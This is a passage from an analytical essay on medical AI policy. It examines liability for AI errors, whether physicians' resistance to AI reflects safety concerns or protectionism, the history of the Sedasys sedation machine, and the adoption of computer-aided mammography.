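Under the AMA's proposal, some injured patients could have nobody to sue. Stanford HAI warns that patients may struggle to bring claims against developers because product liability rules are poorly suited to intangible and opaque software. Medical device makers may also argue that FDA authorisation blocks claims under state law, a defence that a Louisiana court considered in *Dickson v. Dexcom* in 2024. That case did not directly involve AI, but many AI devices reach the market by the same route. If Alabama had also shielded doctors, the family there could have lost its claims against both the developer and the doctors. Compulsory insurance for developers would not help a patient whose claim against the developer fails.

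The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and Public Citizen, which advocates for patients, have long made this kind of objection to limits on malpractice suits. They argue that such limits leave injured patients without compensation and give doctors less reason to be careful. Trial lawyers also have a financial interest, since they usually take a share of the damages. The argument about compensation is stronger than the one about care, because a 2020 review by Michelle Mello and colleagues found little evidence that a greater threat of lawsuits improves the quality of care.

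Developers can respond that they don't control how customers use their software, and that a doctor examines the patient and chooses whether to act. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill that is nearly the opposite of the AMA's proposal. It would protect developers from civil suits over AI used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers disclosed how their systems work. The professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, is asking the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because hospitals have difficulty finding flaws in opaque software.

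Academics are less inclined to assign all liability to one party. Ravi Parikh, a doctor who co-wrote an article on AI liability in *The Milbank Quarterly*, told MDedge that liability becomes "murkier" when the AI has more influence than the clinician over what happens to the patient. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. If he is right, doctors may get some of the relief they want without a new statute, though the Alabama ruling went the other way.

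### Final judgment without the consequences

Under AMA policy, a qualified human should be able to intervene or override AI in medical decisions, with few exceptions. "Qualified" means a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. A doctor must also do the final review of anything AI writes on her behalf. The AMA's June 2026 conditions for autonomous tools also keep the treating physician in charge.

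Like the licence term that protected the Alabama developer, these policies leave the final decision to the doctor, so a vendor could quote the AMA in court. If doctors insist on making that decision because they catch the software's errors, it's hard to see why they should be immune from liability when they carelessly miss one.

The AMA can reply that doctors catch some errors and not others, as the trials of oversight found. A doctor might notice that a recommended drug is on the patient's list of allergies, but not that the developer trained the software on too few patients with kidney disease. She can reasonably make the final decision and be liable only for the kind of error she could have caught. But the more errors the AMA describes as impossible for a doctor to catch, the less her approval protects patients.

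Whether a doctor is protected therefore depends largely on what "used as intended" means. If the instructions require doctors to check each recommendation against the patient's record, a doctor who signs without looking has not used the tool as intended and would get no protection. If the phrase means only that she used it for the right kind of patient, the law would protect her even though she ignored the swollen calf.

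Several versions of the proposal avoid the contradiction. Developers of autonomous AI could be liable for its errors, because no doctor judged the individual case, though a doctor who directed an unsuitable patient to the system would still be liable for that choice. An employer could be liable for a tool that it forces doctors to use and won't let them overrule. Doctors could also be exempt from liability for defects that a careful check would not have revealed. Negligence law already tends to produce this result, so a statute would mainly spare doctors some uncertainty and expense.

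For assistive tools, courts could divide damages according to fault. If a defect made the software miss a blood clot and the doctor ignored the patient's swollen calf, the developer and the doctor would both pay. The patient would still need a workable claim against the developer, so legislators would have to fix product liability law before they protect doctors, or at the same time. Alternatively, developers and hospitals could pay into a no-fault fund that compensates patients without a finding of negligence, like the US fund for vaccine injuries.

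## The argument that doctors will block AI to protect their income

Medical bodies say they want the final word over clinical AI for their patients' sake, but several economists and commentators expect doctors' income to matter more. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Health Care Value Chain*, the health economists Dranove and Garthwaite (2024) predict that doctors will tolerate AI that complements their work, while AI that substitutes for them "will be met with stubborn resistance". They suspect that doctors will win any fight with insurers over such AI, because patients trust doctors more.

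In *Managing the AI Backlash*, Edoardo Campanella compares professional associations with medieval craft guilds. The guilds were generally open to inventions that helped their members work but fought inventions that replaced those members. In fifteenth-century Cologne, for example, the masters of the linen-twisters' guild banned horse-powered twisting wheels. Campanella expects doctors to insist on making the final decision in AI-assisted diagnosis.

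In *Primary Care Shortages Are Driving Patients to AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Gardner and Singer (2026) write that they would not be surprised if licensed professionals urged lawmakers, in the name of "patient safety", to stop patients from consulting AI without a clinician's oversight. In March 2023, the technology investor Marc Andreessen made the broader claim that AI is "already illegal across most of the economy" (Fortune, 2023). He blamed occupational licensing and cartels, among other barriers, according to BusinessNow.mt. As an investor in technology companies, he also has money at stake.

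### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Licensed professions gain by limiting substitutes for their members' work.
2. Organised medicine has the power to limit substitutes and has used it.
3. AI substitutes for work that doctors bill for.
4. Medical bodies will therefore oppose AI beyond what patient safety warrants.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that doctors have a motive and the means to block AI. For the conclusion to follow, medical bodies must also act on that motive and seek tighter restrictions than safety requires.

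### How a licence can raise doctors' income

Licensing keeps untrained people from treating patients. It also reduces the number of people who can compete with doctors, which tends to raise the price of a doctor's time. A good substitute, whether a nurse or a program, would lower that price.

*Price Discrimination in Medicine* (Kessel, 1958) argued that doctors could charge rich patients more than poor ones for the same service because medical societies could punish any doctor who attracted rich patients by charging less. A doctor who lost his membership could also lose access to hospitals. Economists had long explained the price difference as monopoly pricing, but that didn't explain why the many doctors in practice didn't compete for rich patients on price. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman concluded that states should stop requiring a licence to practise medicine. He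 thought it would be enough for the state to certify qualified doctors and leave patients free to see uncertified practitioners.

In 1963, Kenneth Arrow gave reasons why medicine differs from a competitive market. Patients usually can't judge the treatment they are buying, so they have to trust the doctor. For example, a patient taking the wrong blood-pressure drug may not find out for years. Licensing gives patients some assurance that the doctor is competent, and it can also raise doctors' income.

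The premise that doctors gain from limits on substitutes has good support. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) examines state limits on nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training in diagnosis and prescribing. Where only doctors could prescribe controlled drugs, doctors earned more and nurse practitioners earned less. Stricter rules also raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%. American doctors' average earnings, nearly $350,000 in 2017 according to Dranove and Garthwaite, are weaker evidence because they could reflect long training as well as limited competition.

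### The campaign against prepaid plans

In the 1930s, government employees in Washington set up a non-profit plan called Group Health Association. Members paid in advance for medical care and hospital treatment, and the plan employed doctors on full-time salaries. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that this arrangement broke the code of ethics of the AMA and its Washington affiliate. The plan also threatened the pricing that Kessel described. San José State University's *The AMA and Prepaid Medical Plans* explains that rich patients could avoid paying more for each treatment by joining a plan that charged a flat fee.

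The federal government prosecuted the AMA and the affiliate for conspiring to restrain trade, and a jury convicted both in April 1941. Time reported that they had influenced doctors and hospitals to boycott the plan, which had 3,300 members, and that the court fined them $2,500 and $1,500. Two other associations and 21 individuals were not convicted, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Medical Association v. United States* (1943). The appeals court said in 1942 that losing opportunities to social change "does not justify or excuse the use of criminal methods", as quoted in the newspaper report *Violated by Doctors*, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions six to none the following year.

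The case proves that the AMA was once willing to break the law to stop a rival way of providing care. Some doctors may still have objected to salaried practice for reasons other than money, because a plan that collects fees in advance can save by giving too little care. Later research found some basis for that worry. Manning, Leibowitz and colleagues (1984), in *A Controlled Trial of the Effect of a Prepaid Group Practice on Use of Services*, randomly assigned people to a prepaid plan in Seattle or to ordinary fee-for-service care. The plan's patients had about 40% fewer hospital admissions. Ware, Brook and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of Health Outcomes at a Health Maintenance Organisation with Those of Fee-for-Service Care*, found that the average patient did about as well in the plan, but that people who were both poor and already ill did worse. A rule protecting those patients would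 have addressed the concern without a boycott of the whole plan.

### Nurse practitioners and patient safety

The AMA still lobbies against expanding what other health professions are allowed to do. Its campaign to restrict independent practice by nurse practitioners is the closest human parallel to the dispute over autonomous AI. The evidence on whether these restrictions protect patients is mixed.

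*Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians* (Mundinger, Kane and colleagues, 2000) compared 1,316 patients randomly assigned to a nurse practitioner or a doctor with the same authority. After six months, the two groups' health did not differ significantly, but the trial was too short to detect problems such as missed cancers. Kleiner and colleagues found no sign that stricter state rules affected infant deaths or malpractice premiums, though both are crude measures of the quality of routine care.

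*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) found a less favourable result in the emergency departments of the US veterans' health system. Treatment by a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor raised preventable hospital stays over the next 30 days by about 20%. But performance varied more within each profession than between the two, so many nurse practitioners did better than many doctors.

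Limits on nurse practitioners therefore probably protect some emergency patients, but there is little evidence that they protect patients in routine primary care. The limits may even harm patients who have no doctor to see instead. According to Gardner and Singer, 92 million Americans live in areas short of primary care. The AMA's general demand for physician-led teams goes further than this evidence supports. Protectionism could explain that, but so could doctors overrating the value of their own training.

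### How much power organised medicine still has

In the 1990s many insurers hired companies to check whether treatment was necessary. At Interqual, for example, a nurse entered a patient's details into a computer, and an algorithm determined whether the patient met the criteria for hospital care. Doctors complained that the algorithm was opaque and left out much of what they knew about the patient. The reviews also took up doctors' time and threatened their role as "captain of the team", as Dranove and Garthwaite put it.

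Doctors won at first. Many states exposed insurers to malpractice rules, and by the early 2000s the reviews had become purely advisory, according to Dranove and Garthwaite. Lobbying wasn't the only reason, since patients also disliked the reviews and studies had found no consistent savings. The victory didn't last, as doctors' current complaints about prior authorization show.

Other evidence suggests that the profession has become weaker. Large health plans can negotiate lower fees with doctors, as Healthcare Economist (2006) noted in a summary of Kessel's work. More than half of US states now let nurse practitioners practise without a doctor's supervision, despite the AMA's opposition. *Encroachment on the Medical Profession* (Shachar, Baruch and King, 2026) argues that politicians and courts have sharply reduced doctors' control over their own field, including in abortion and vaccine policy.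 Technology companies are also much richer opponents than nurses. *Will AI Replace Doctors?* (2025), a blog post by The Sheriff of Sodium, estimates that doctors' professional fees amount to about 1.5% of US economic output. It argues that AI companies want that money and have the political and financial means to pursue it.

Existing law already favours doctors. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) describes licensing as the strongest legal barrier to automation, because a machine can't qualify for a licence by itself. A company that wants software to practise medicine usually needs a new law or a waiver, and its opponents only have to block it. Organised medicine can therefore delay autonomous AI with less power than it had in 1938, though perhaps not indefinitely.

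### AI that replaces billed work

Whether AI threatens a doctor's income depends on which of her tasks it takes over. Dranove and Garthwaite list the ten services that earned radiologists and general internists the most in 2020 from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans. Imaging accounts for about 94% of the radiologists' total for these services. Office, hospital and nursing-home visits, plus a small amount for phone calls, account for about 92% of the internists' total. Software that reads scans without a doctor would compete directly with radiologists for paid work. An ambient scribe takes over typing, which internists can't bill for.

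Even within radiology, the income at stake varies by type of scan. Medicare paid about $1.13 billion for 18.9 million CT scans, or about $60 each, and $284 million for 32 million X-rays, or about $9 each. If radiologists cared only about income, they should resist AI more strongly for CT scans than for chest X-rays.

Doctors' financial interest is less clear for prescription renewals. Doctors often earn nothing for renewing a prescription by message, but they can bill for a visit if they ask the patient to come in. Software that handles renewals could therefore spare some doctors unpaid work while reducing the income of others.

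Fees also adjust slowly. Medicare bases them on the time and other resources a service requires, and most private insurers follow its scale. If AI halves the work but the fee stays the same, a doctor who uses it earns more per hour. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, expects clinicians to oppose lower payment rates where AI saves labour. Dranove and Garthwaite point out that high fees give insurers a reason to move the work to somebody cheaper. An assistive tool can therefore raise doctors' income at first and later help nurse practitioners replace them.

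### Shortages, salaries and seniority

A shortage of doctors makes competition from AI less threatening. Gardner and Singer expect the US shortage of primary care doctors to grow from 15,600 to 70,600 by 2038. Ehrenfeld (2025) wrote for the AMA in *Prioritizing humanity in our AI future* that the workforce can't grow as fast as the country needs. A family doctor with a long waiting list can replace the patients she loses to software, perhaps with sicker ones whose visits bring in more money. But a shortage also gives doctors bargaining power, which they would lose if software became good enough to end the shortage.

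Salaries also weaken the link between AI and American doctors' income, as they do in NHS hospitals. Most American doctors are now employees, so when software does a task, their employer may lose the fee or save on labour. But a doctor whose pay depends on what she bills could lose income immediately, and any employed doctor could lose her job later if her employer decides it needs fewer doctors.

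Doctors who own their practices may profit from autonomous AI. Campanella expects partners in law firms to welcome software that does their junior colleagues' work, as long as the partners keep the most valuable tasks. Medicine could divide in the same way, with practice owners using AI instead of hiring young doctors. The AMA's House of Delegates is older and more senior than its membership, so a policy that protected the delegates' incomes might protect senior doctors' work more than trainees' jobs.

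Some autonomous AI therefore replaces work that doctors bill for, but most tools that doctors use now do not. If doctors oppose AI to protect their income, they would resist the products that replace billed work rather than clinical AI as a whole.

### Two motives for the same vote

The AMA's debate in June 2026 shows why statements alone reveal little about motives. According to the blog Awesome Capital (2026), a delegate named Patel described an AI program that mistook a patient's haemoglobin level of 11.2 for an HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and diagnosed diabetes. Leanna Knight, a delegate for residents and fellows, said the House could state that AI "should not be replacing physicians".

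Patel's example describes a specific danger, while Knight's statement could come from concern for patients, jobs or both. The two delegates could still vote for the same policy, so votes are weak evidence of motive. Anger is also weak evidence. The physician Vinay Prasad called doctors' online response to the *JAMA* article "fierce", but people get angry about bad arguments as well as threats to their livelihood.

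If sincere and protectionist medical bodies are equally likely to mention patient safety, a reader can't tell them apart by whether they mention it. A useful test looks at situations where the two would usually behave differently. Suppose that four in five protectionist bodies would ignore good evidence that a product is safe, but only one in five sincere bodies would. If both kinds were equally common, a body that ignored such evidence would have an 80% chance of being protectionist. Nobody has measured these rates, so the tests below can only make one explanation more or less likely.

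### Whether the objection yields to evidence

If a medical body's real concern is safety, good enough evidence should change its position. It could show this most clearly by naming that evidence in advance, for example by agreeing to accept software that made fewer serious errors than doctors on 10,000 laboratory reports. A body that asked for a new kind of trial each time the software passed the last one would look protectionist.

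A medical association with sincere concerns about an AI product can have good reasons to ask for more evidence after a trial. The trial may have left out frail patients, or the developer may have changed the software since. If the association drops its objection, that is by itself only weak evidence that the objection was sincere, because doctors might drop it once they find a way to bill for using the product.

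### Whether AI and human rivals face the same standard

If a medical body demanded a randomised trial before software could adjust blood-pressure drugs, but let pharmacists do so after a short course, safety alone wouldn't explain the demand unless the body could point to a relevant difference. The AMA is fairly consistent here, since it wants both nurse practitioners and autonomous AI to work in physician-led teams. This doesn't rule out protectionism, because a body that wanted to protect doctors' income would oppose both rivals.

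Doctors make mistakes too, so the standard for AI is also worth comparing with the one for doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model state law that would require AI to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". A body that rejects this standard needs a reason why AI should have to do better. There are some good reasons, such as that a software fault can harm thousands of patients in the same way before anyone notices, whereas a careless doctor harms only her own patients.

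### Whether opposition tracks income at risk

If income drives opposition, the doctors who would lose the most income from a product should oppose it most. The best test would compare doctors in the same specialty judging the same product, some paid a fee for the task and others paid a salary. Comparing specialties is less reliable because the doctors with the most to lose often know the most about the risks. For example, anesthesiologists would lose work to a machine that sedates patients, but they also know best what can go wrong during sedation.

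Some opponents, such as the patient advocates who signed Public Citizen's letter, have no fees to lose. Their opposition shows that people can hold the objection sincerely, but doctors who share it may still be trying to protect their income.

Dranove and Garthwaite argue that companies that expect resistance from doctors will design their products to avoid it. A company might require a doctor to sign off on the output of a program that could work alone, and then nobody would oppose it. The products that most threaten doctors' income may never reach the market, so the record of public disputes could understate how much income motivates doctors' resistance.

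### Whether a narrower rule would meet the concern

A ban on AI diagnosis would prevent the laboratory error that Patel described, but so would requiring a person or a second program to check any result that leads to a new diagnosis. A medical body that still insists on a ban should be able to name a danger that this narrower rule would miss.

Some researchers have proposed narrower rules for autonomous AI as a whole. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask whether it is time to license AI. Axios reports that Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel want a licensing system like the one for doctors. Bergman's article calls for a federal office to run it, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

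Choosing the broader rule isn't proof of bad faith, because narrow rules are harder to write and enforce. An inspector can more easily check whether a doctor signed a prescription than whether the software stayed within its permitted uses. A narrow rule can also be protectionist. For example, requiring a doctor to approve every case sounds milder than a ban, but it could remove most of the savings.

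### Whether the body criticises AI that threatens no doctor's income

A medical association that is concerned about safety should also object to dangerous AI that takes no work from doctors. The AMA's complaints about insurers' software aren't good evidence of this concern, because denied claims cost doctors money. Its warning about errors in AI-written notes is better evidence, because AI scribes save doctors unpaid work.

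The AMA's April 2026 letter to members of Congress is a partial example. In it, the AMA asked for stronger regulation of chatbots that people use for mental health problems, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA urges federal oversight of AI chatbots* (2026). John Whyte cited emotional dependency, misinformation and poor responses to crises, but said the tools might also widen access to help. Chatbots compete to some extent with psychiatrists, though many of their users would not otherwise see one.

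Passing this test shows that a medical association cares about some risks, but it could still exaggerate others when its members' income is at stake. Criticism is also easy to make when doctors lose nothing by it. Silence is weak evidence too, because a society of eye surgeons, for example, has little reason to comment on mental health chatbots.

### Mixed motives and fear of lawsuits

Members of a medical association may back the same resolution for different reasons. It may pass because 200 delegates fear for patients and 100 fear for their jobs, and the adopted text doesn't record which reason decided the vote. Individual doctors may not know their own motives either. People find it easier to believe in a danger when that belief also protects their income, and the belief can be sincere.

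Doctors' motives also don't determine whether a restriction on AI is justified. A doctor who looks for faults in a competing AI product because she fears losing income may still find a real one.

Fear of lawsuits complicates the tests further. A doctor who would have to pay for an autonomous system's mistakes might oppose it even if it did well in trials and she earned a fixed salary. She would then fail the evidence test even though she wasn't protecting her income. If opposition falls when the developer or the government accepts liability, legal risk was probably a large part of the reason for it.

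## The sedation machine that anesthesiologists opposed

Sedasys was a Johnson & Johnson machine that gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and upper endoscopies (camera examinations of the gullet and stomach) without an anesthesiologist in the room. The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed it, few hospitals adopted it, and the company withdrew it in March 2016. The machine followed fixed rules and predated modern AI, but people still cite it more than any other case of professional resistance, because it threatened a service that a very well-paid specialty billed separately, and it failed after that specialty lobbied against it.

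### The rule about propofol

Propofol works within minutes and wears off quickly, but a slightly larger dose can turn sedation into general anesthesia and stop a patient's breathing. Under its US label, only people who are trained in general anesthesia and not involved in the procedure should give it for anesthesia or for the kind of sedation anesthesia staff provide. A gastroenterologist could therefore either have a nurse give midazolam and an opioid, which leave patients drowsy for longer, or bring in an anesthesiologist or nurse anesthetist to give propofol.

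In 2005 the American College of Gastroenterology asked the FDA to remove the restriction from propofol's label. The only witnesses at an FDA committee hearing were three anesthesiologists who defended the label, one of whom ran an anesthesia company, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol* (2005). The FDA rejected the petition in August 2010, concluding that the gastroenterologists had not shown the warning to be unnecessary, the society reported in *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010).

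Sedasys offered a way around the label. Soeren Mattke, a RAND Corporation researcher, called it "a patch" in Ready's *Automation and Anesthesia* (2015). By defending the label, the society helped preserve the rule that made the machine worth buying.

### How the machine worked

According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), the doctor or nurse entered a dose rate, at first no higher than 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. At 50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, an 80-kilogram patient would get 4 milligrams a minute. The machine calculated a starting dose, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate.

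The machine tracked the patient's blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested alertness by prompting the patient, through an earpiece and a vibrating handset, to squeeze the handset. If the patient responded slowly, the machine limited any increase in the dose. If blood oxygen fell to about 92%, or breathing slowed, it sounded an alarm, paused the drug and later resumed at a lower rate. If blood oxygen fell further or breathing stopped, it shut off the drug until a clinician restarted it. It also gave the patient more oxygen as blood oxygen fell.

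The software could reduce the dose but never raise it, as Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017) stress in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy*. Clinicians could press a button for an extra dose, with at least 90 seconds between presses. They did so in 77% of the colonoscopies in the main trial, and the extra doses made up 27% of the propofol. The machine warned them if the patient had stopped breathing, but it did not block the extra dose.

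Sedasys was therefore much less autonomous than its reputation suggests. It assisted the gastroenterologist and nurse, and replaced the anesthesiologist. In that respect the dispute resembled the AMA's fights over nurse practitioners.

### The trial

Between March and October 2007, eight US centres randomly assigned 1,000 adults to sedation with Sedasys or with midazolam and an opioid. In both groups, a gastroenterologist directed the sedation and a nurse without training in general anesthesia gave it. The main outcome combined the number, depth and duration of drops in a patient's blood oxygen below 90%, counting only drops that lasted more than 15 seconds. A patient who spent 20 seconds at 85% would score 100 (5 percentage points times 20 seconds).

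| Result | Sedasys | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen score, colonoscopy (lower is better) | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Oxygen score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 (difference not significant) |
| Low oxygen, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Breathing pause over 30 seconds, colonoscopy | 35% | 33% |
| Recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction out of 100, colonoscopy | 92 | 76 |
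| Deeper sedation than intended, all patients | 12 of 496 | 5 of 504 |

No Sedasys patient had a serious complication. But the machine's better oxygen score may have come partly from extra oxygen rather than from safer dosing. Patients in the two groups stopped breathing about equally often, and Sedasys automatically raised the oxygen supply when a patient's oxygen level dropped, whereas the trial only required the other group to receive a fixed minimum.

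The figures for deep sedation worried the FDA more. Five Sedasys patients slipped into general anesthesia, compared with one in the other group, according to the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011). The manufacturer replied that none of the five had stopped breathing or run low on oxygen. These numbers are too small to show reliably that the machine caused more deep sedation, or to rule out a rare disaster. The FDA also objected that the trial had not compared Sedasys with propofol given by anesthesia staff. The manufacturer answered that the machine would replace midazolam. That was true in some hospitals, but the promised savings came from replacing anesthesiologists.

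### From a favourable vote to a restricted approval

On 28 May 2009, an FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 to recommend approving the machine with conditions. All ten members wanted one person in the room whose only job was to watch the sedation and the patient's airway. But in February 2010 the FDA told the company that it could not approve the machine. The agency was concerned about the deep sedation, and nobody had tested whether the proposed training would prepare staff to deal with it.

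The American Society of Anesthesiologists had spoken against Sedasys at the panel meeting and now supported the rejection. Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's concerns, including a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. These overlapped with the FDA's reasons, but the society's opposition may not have changed the outcome. The FDA was cautious about propofol in general, and that summer it also turned down the gastroenterologists, who were not selling a machine.

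The company appealed. The FDA issued a formal denial in October 2010, agreed in November to review that decision, and scheduled a hearing for December 2011. By the end of February 2012, it had sent a letter saying the machine was approvable. It approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013 for adults who were healthy or had only mild disease. Staff had to complete special training, and an anesthesia professional had to be on site, ready to help in an emergency.

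The FDA also specified two studies whose results could lift the last restriction. In the first, of 866 patients, staff had to respond to every alarm. In the second, of 7,430 patients, the restriction would stay if anesthesia professionals had to rescue two patients, or one if poor training was the cause.

After the approval, the society set up a committee to examine the restrictions, planned to meet the manufacturer about supervision and training, and sought a closer role in FDA decisions on future devices, according to *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* in Becker's ASC Review. In 2014 it issued guidance for hospitals using the machine but did not endorse it. A Washington Post report, reprinted in the Americus Times-Recorder as *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015), says the society dropped its outright opposition once approval looked likely and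 pushed for restrictive guidelines instead.

### One busy hospital and few others

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, began using Sedasys in September 2014. In the first year its doctors performed 2,677 colonoscopies with the machine, not counting visits that combined colonoscopy with another procedure. Lin and colleagues report that patients spent 31 minutes in recovery, compared with 46 for similar patients the year before. Two patients briefly needed a mask to help them breathe, and no patient had a serious complication from the sedation. The study had no complication figures for the earlier patients, and five of its authors had consulted for the manufacturer.

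By May 2015 only four US hospitals were using Sedasys. Ten months later Johnson & Johnson announced its withdrawal.

### What the machine saved, and for whom

Tobe's *SEDASYS, a robotic anesthesiologist* puts the cost of an anesthesiologist at $600 to $2,000. The usual comparison uses only the top of that range, $2,000, against $150 to $200 for the machine; both figures appear in the Post's report. Over the full range, replacing an anesthesiologist would save between $400 and $1,850.

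A hospital would not necessarily keep that saving, because insurers and patients pay the anesthesiologist's fee. At $150 to $200 a case, the fees for Virginia Mason's roughly 300 procedures a month would have been $45,000 to $60,000. The hospital itself paid for the machine, which Ready puts at about $50 a case. That would have been around $15,000 a month, nearly covered by the just over $14,000 a month it saved in overtime for recovery staff. Faster recovery could still have paid for the machine by making room for more patients. The hospital in Toledo, Ohio, that the Post visited hoped to add two or three colonoscopies a day to the 15 in each suite.

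### Why it failed

These payment rules probably explain much of Sedasys's failure. Lin and colleagues write that endoscopy practices had "significant financial incentives" to keep using anesthesia staff. For example, a practice that employs nurse anesthetists and bills for their work would lose that income by buying Sedasys. Doctors' financial interests may therefore have contributed to the machine's failure by discouraging gastroenterologists from buying it, as well as by motivating anesthesiologists to lobby against it.

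The FDA's restrictions made the machine even less attractive. A clinic could not use it without an anesthesia professional on site, and a hospital that had one still had to keep that person available. The machine was also limited to fairly healthy patients, so hospitals had fewer cases to justify training their staff.

Other doctors blamed the sedation itself. In *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018), two anesthesiologists argue that the machine dosed too slowly for quick upper endoscopies and that moderate sedation satisfied neither patients nor doctors. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) had predicted in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that patients would often need deep sedation. Virginia Mason's experience counts against this, since its doctors completed 98.8% of colonoscopies and only four patients were markedly agitated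 or uncomfortable. But that hospital was replacing midazolam, and a clinic whose patients were used to being fully unconscious might have found Sedasys less satisfactory.

More clinics became used to deep sedation while the company waited for approval. Ready cites a 2010 projection that anesthesia staff would attend 53% of colonoscopies by 2015, up from 24% in 2007. If the society's lobbying prolonged the five-year wait between application and approval, that delay may have done more harm than anything the society said after the launch.

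The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a US government summary, lists the society's opposition, the narrow permitted use and the dosing limits as causes of the machine's failure. It draws on published articles, so it adds little independent evidence. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) attributes the machine's slow adoption partly to the society's campaign.

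Opposition within a hospital could matter more than a national campaign. Otto Lin, who led the Virginia Mason study, told Ready that the hospital probably couldn't have adopted Sedasys if its anesthesiologists had objected. The anesthesiologists there were too few to meet demand, and they supported the machine. In Toledo, an administrator had to overcome staff objections even though anesthesiologists were scarce there too. An anesthesiologist at Yale, which had no plans to buy Sedasys, considered it a positive step but advised hospitals to let others try it first.

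Ethicon, the Johnson & Johnson company responsible for the machine, said it was leaving the business to focus on faster-growing products. Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* notes that Johnson & Johnson had announced about 3,000 job cuts in medical devices shortly before. The restructuring may explain why Ethicon gave up the machine in 2016, but it would probably have kept one that sold well.

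Sedasys had also been approved in Europe and Canada since May 2010, but it still failed. German doctors had less need for it because they already used propofol without anesthesiologists. Lin and colleagues cite a study of 24,441 patients in German outpatient practices as evidence that this is safe.

In late 2016, nurses at Virginia Mason began giving propofol through ordinary hospital pumps instead of Sedasys, under the same safety rules. Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2021) report in *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* that the 3,331 patients sedated this way recovered faster than those sedated with Sedasys and had no serious sedation-related complications. Much of the machine's benefit seems to have come from propofol and trained staff rather than automation.

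### Whether the opposition was protectionism

The society's stated objection was specific, and the FDA, which earns no anesthesia fees, shared much of it. The society also held gastroenterologists and nurses to the same standard as the machine, though protectionism could explain that too.

Sibert's *Sedasys for anesthesia* (2013) raises both safety and economic concerns. Karen Sibert, an anesthesiologist, asked who in the room would be able to keep the patient's airway open if oxygen fell and the machine stopped the drug. She also wrote that the society was monitoring the machine's "future economic effect on the profession". She was writing as a member, not on the society's behalf, but her account suggests that money was part of the discussion. Mattke, whose research the manufacturer had funded, told Ready that anesthesia for low-risk endoscopy patients cost about $1 billion a year.

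Evidence had little visible effect on the society's position. The main trial was complete before the society opposed the machine, and by the Post's account the society softened when approval looked likely, not when new results arrived. However, the approval required training and an anesthesia professional nearby, which partly met the society's concern about rescuing patients. Its change in position could therefore reflect either a concern for safety or an acceptance that it had lost.

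Anesthesiologists were also divided. One, Randy Hickle, came up with the idea for the machine, according to *Sedasys Launches Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* in Becker's ASC Review. Another, Steven Shafer of Stanford, chaired the panel that guided its development.

A professional society tried to stop a machine that threatened its members' income, and the machine had a plausible safety problem. The evidence doesn't show that the society's lobbying changed the FDA's decision or that Sedasys would have sold well without the lobbying. Later results with nurses and ordinary pumps suggest that the rule the society defended was stricter than low-risk patients needed, but because those results came after 2010, they don't show that the society acted in bad faith then.

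## AI in radiology and eye screening

Radiologists earn most of their fees by reading scans, so image-reading software competes with specialists more directly than the sedation machine did. American radiologists still adopted one such program almost universally, long before modern AI, even though large studies found that it did not help them find more cancers. This is not what we would expect if doctors resist AI to protect their income, because radiologists should then resist it most.

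### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks spots on a mammogram that might be cancer. The radiologist then decides whether any of them needs further tests, so CAD is an assistive tool. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) trace its spread in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. The FDA approved it in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare began paying more for mammograms read with CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2016 more than 92% of US facilities offering digital mammography had a CAD system, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*

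Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 and 129,807 read without it. They used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that radiologists caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer whom they cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
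| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Of these, non-invasive cancers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Share of cancers caught by the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

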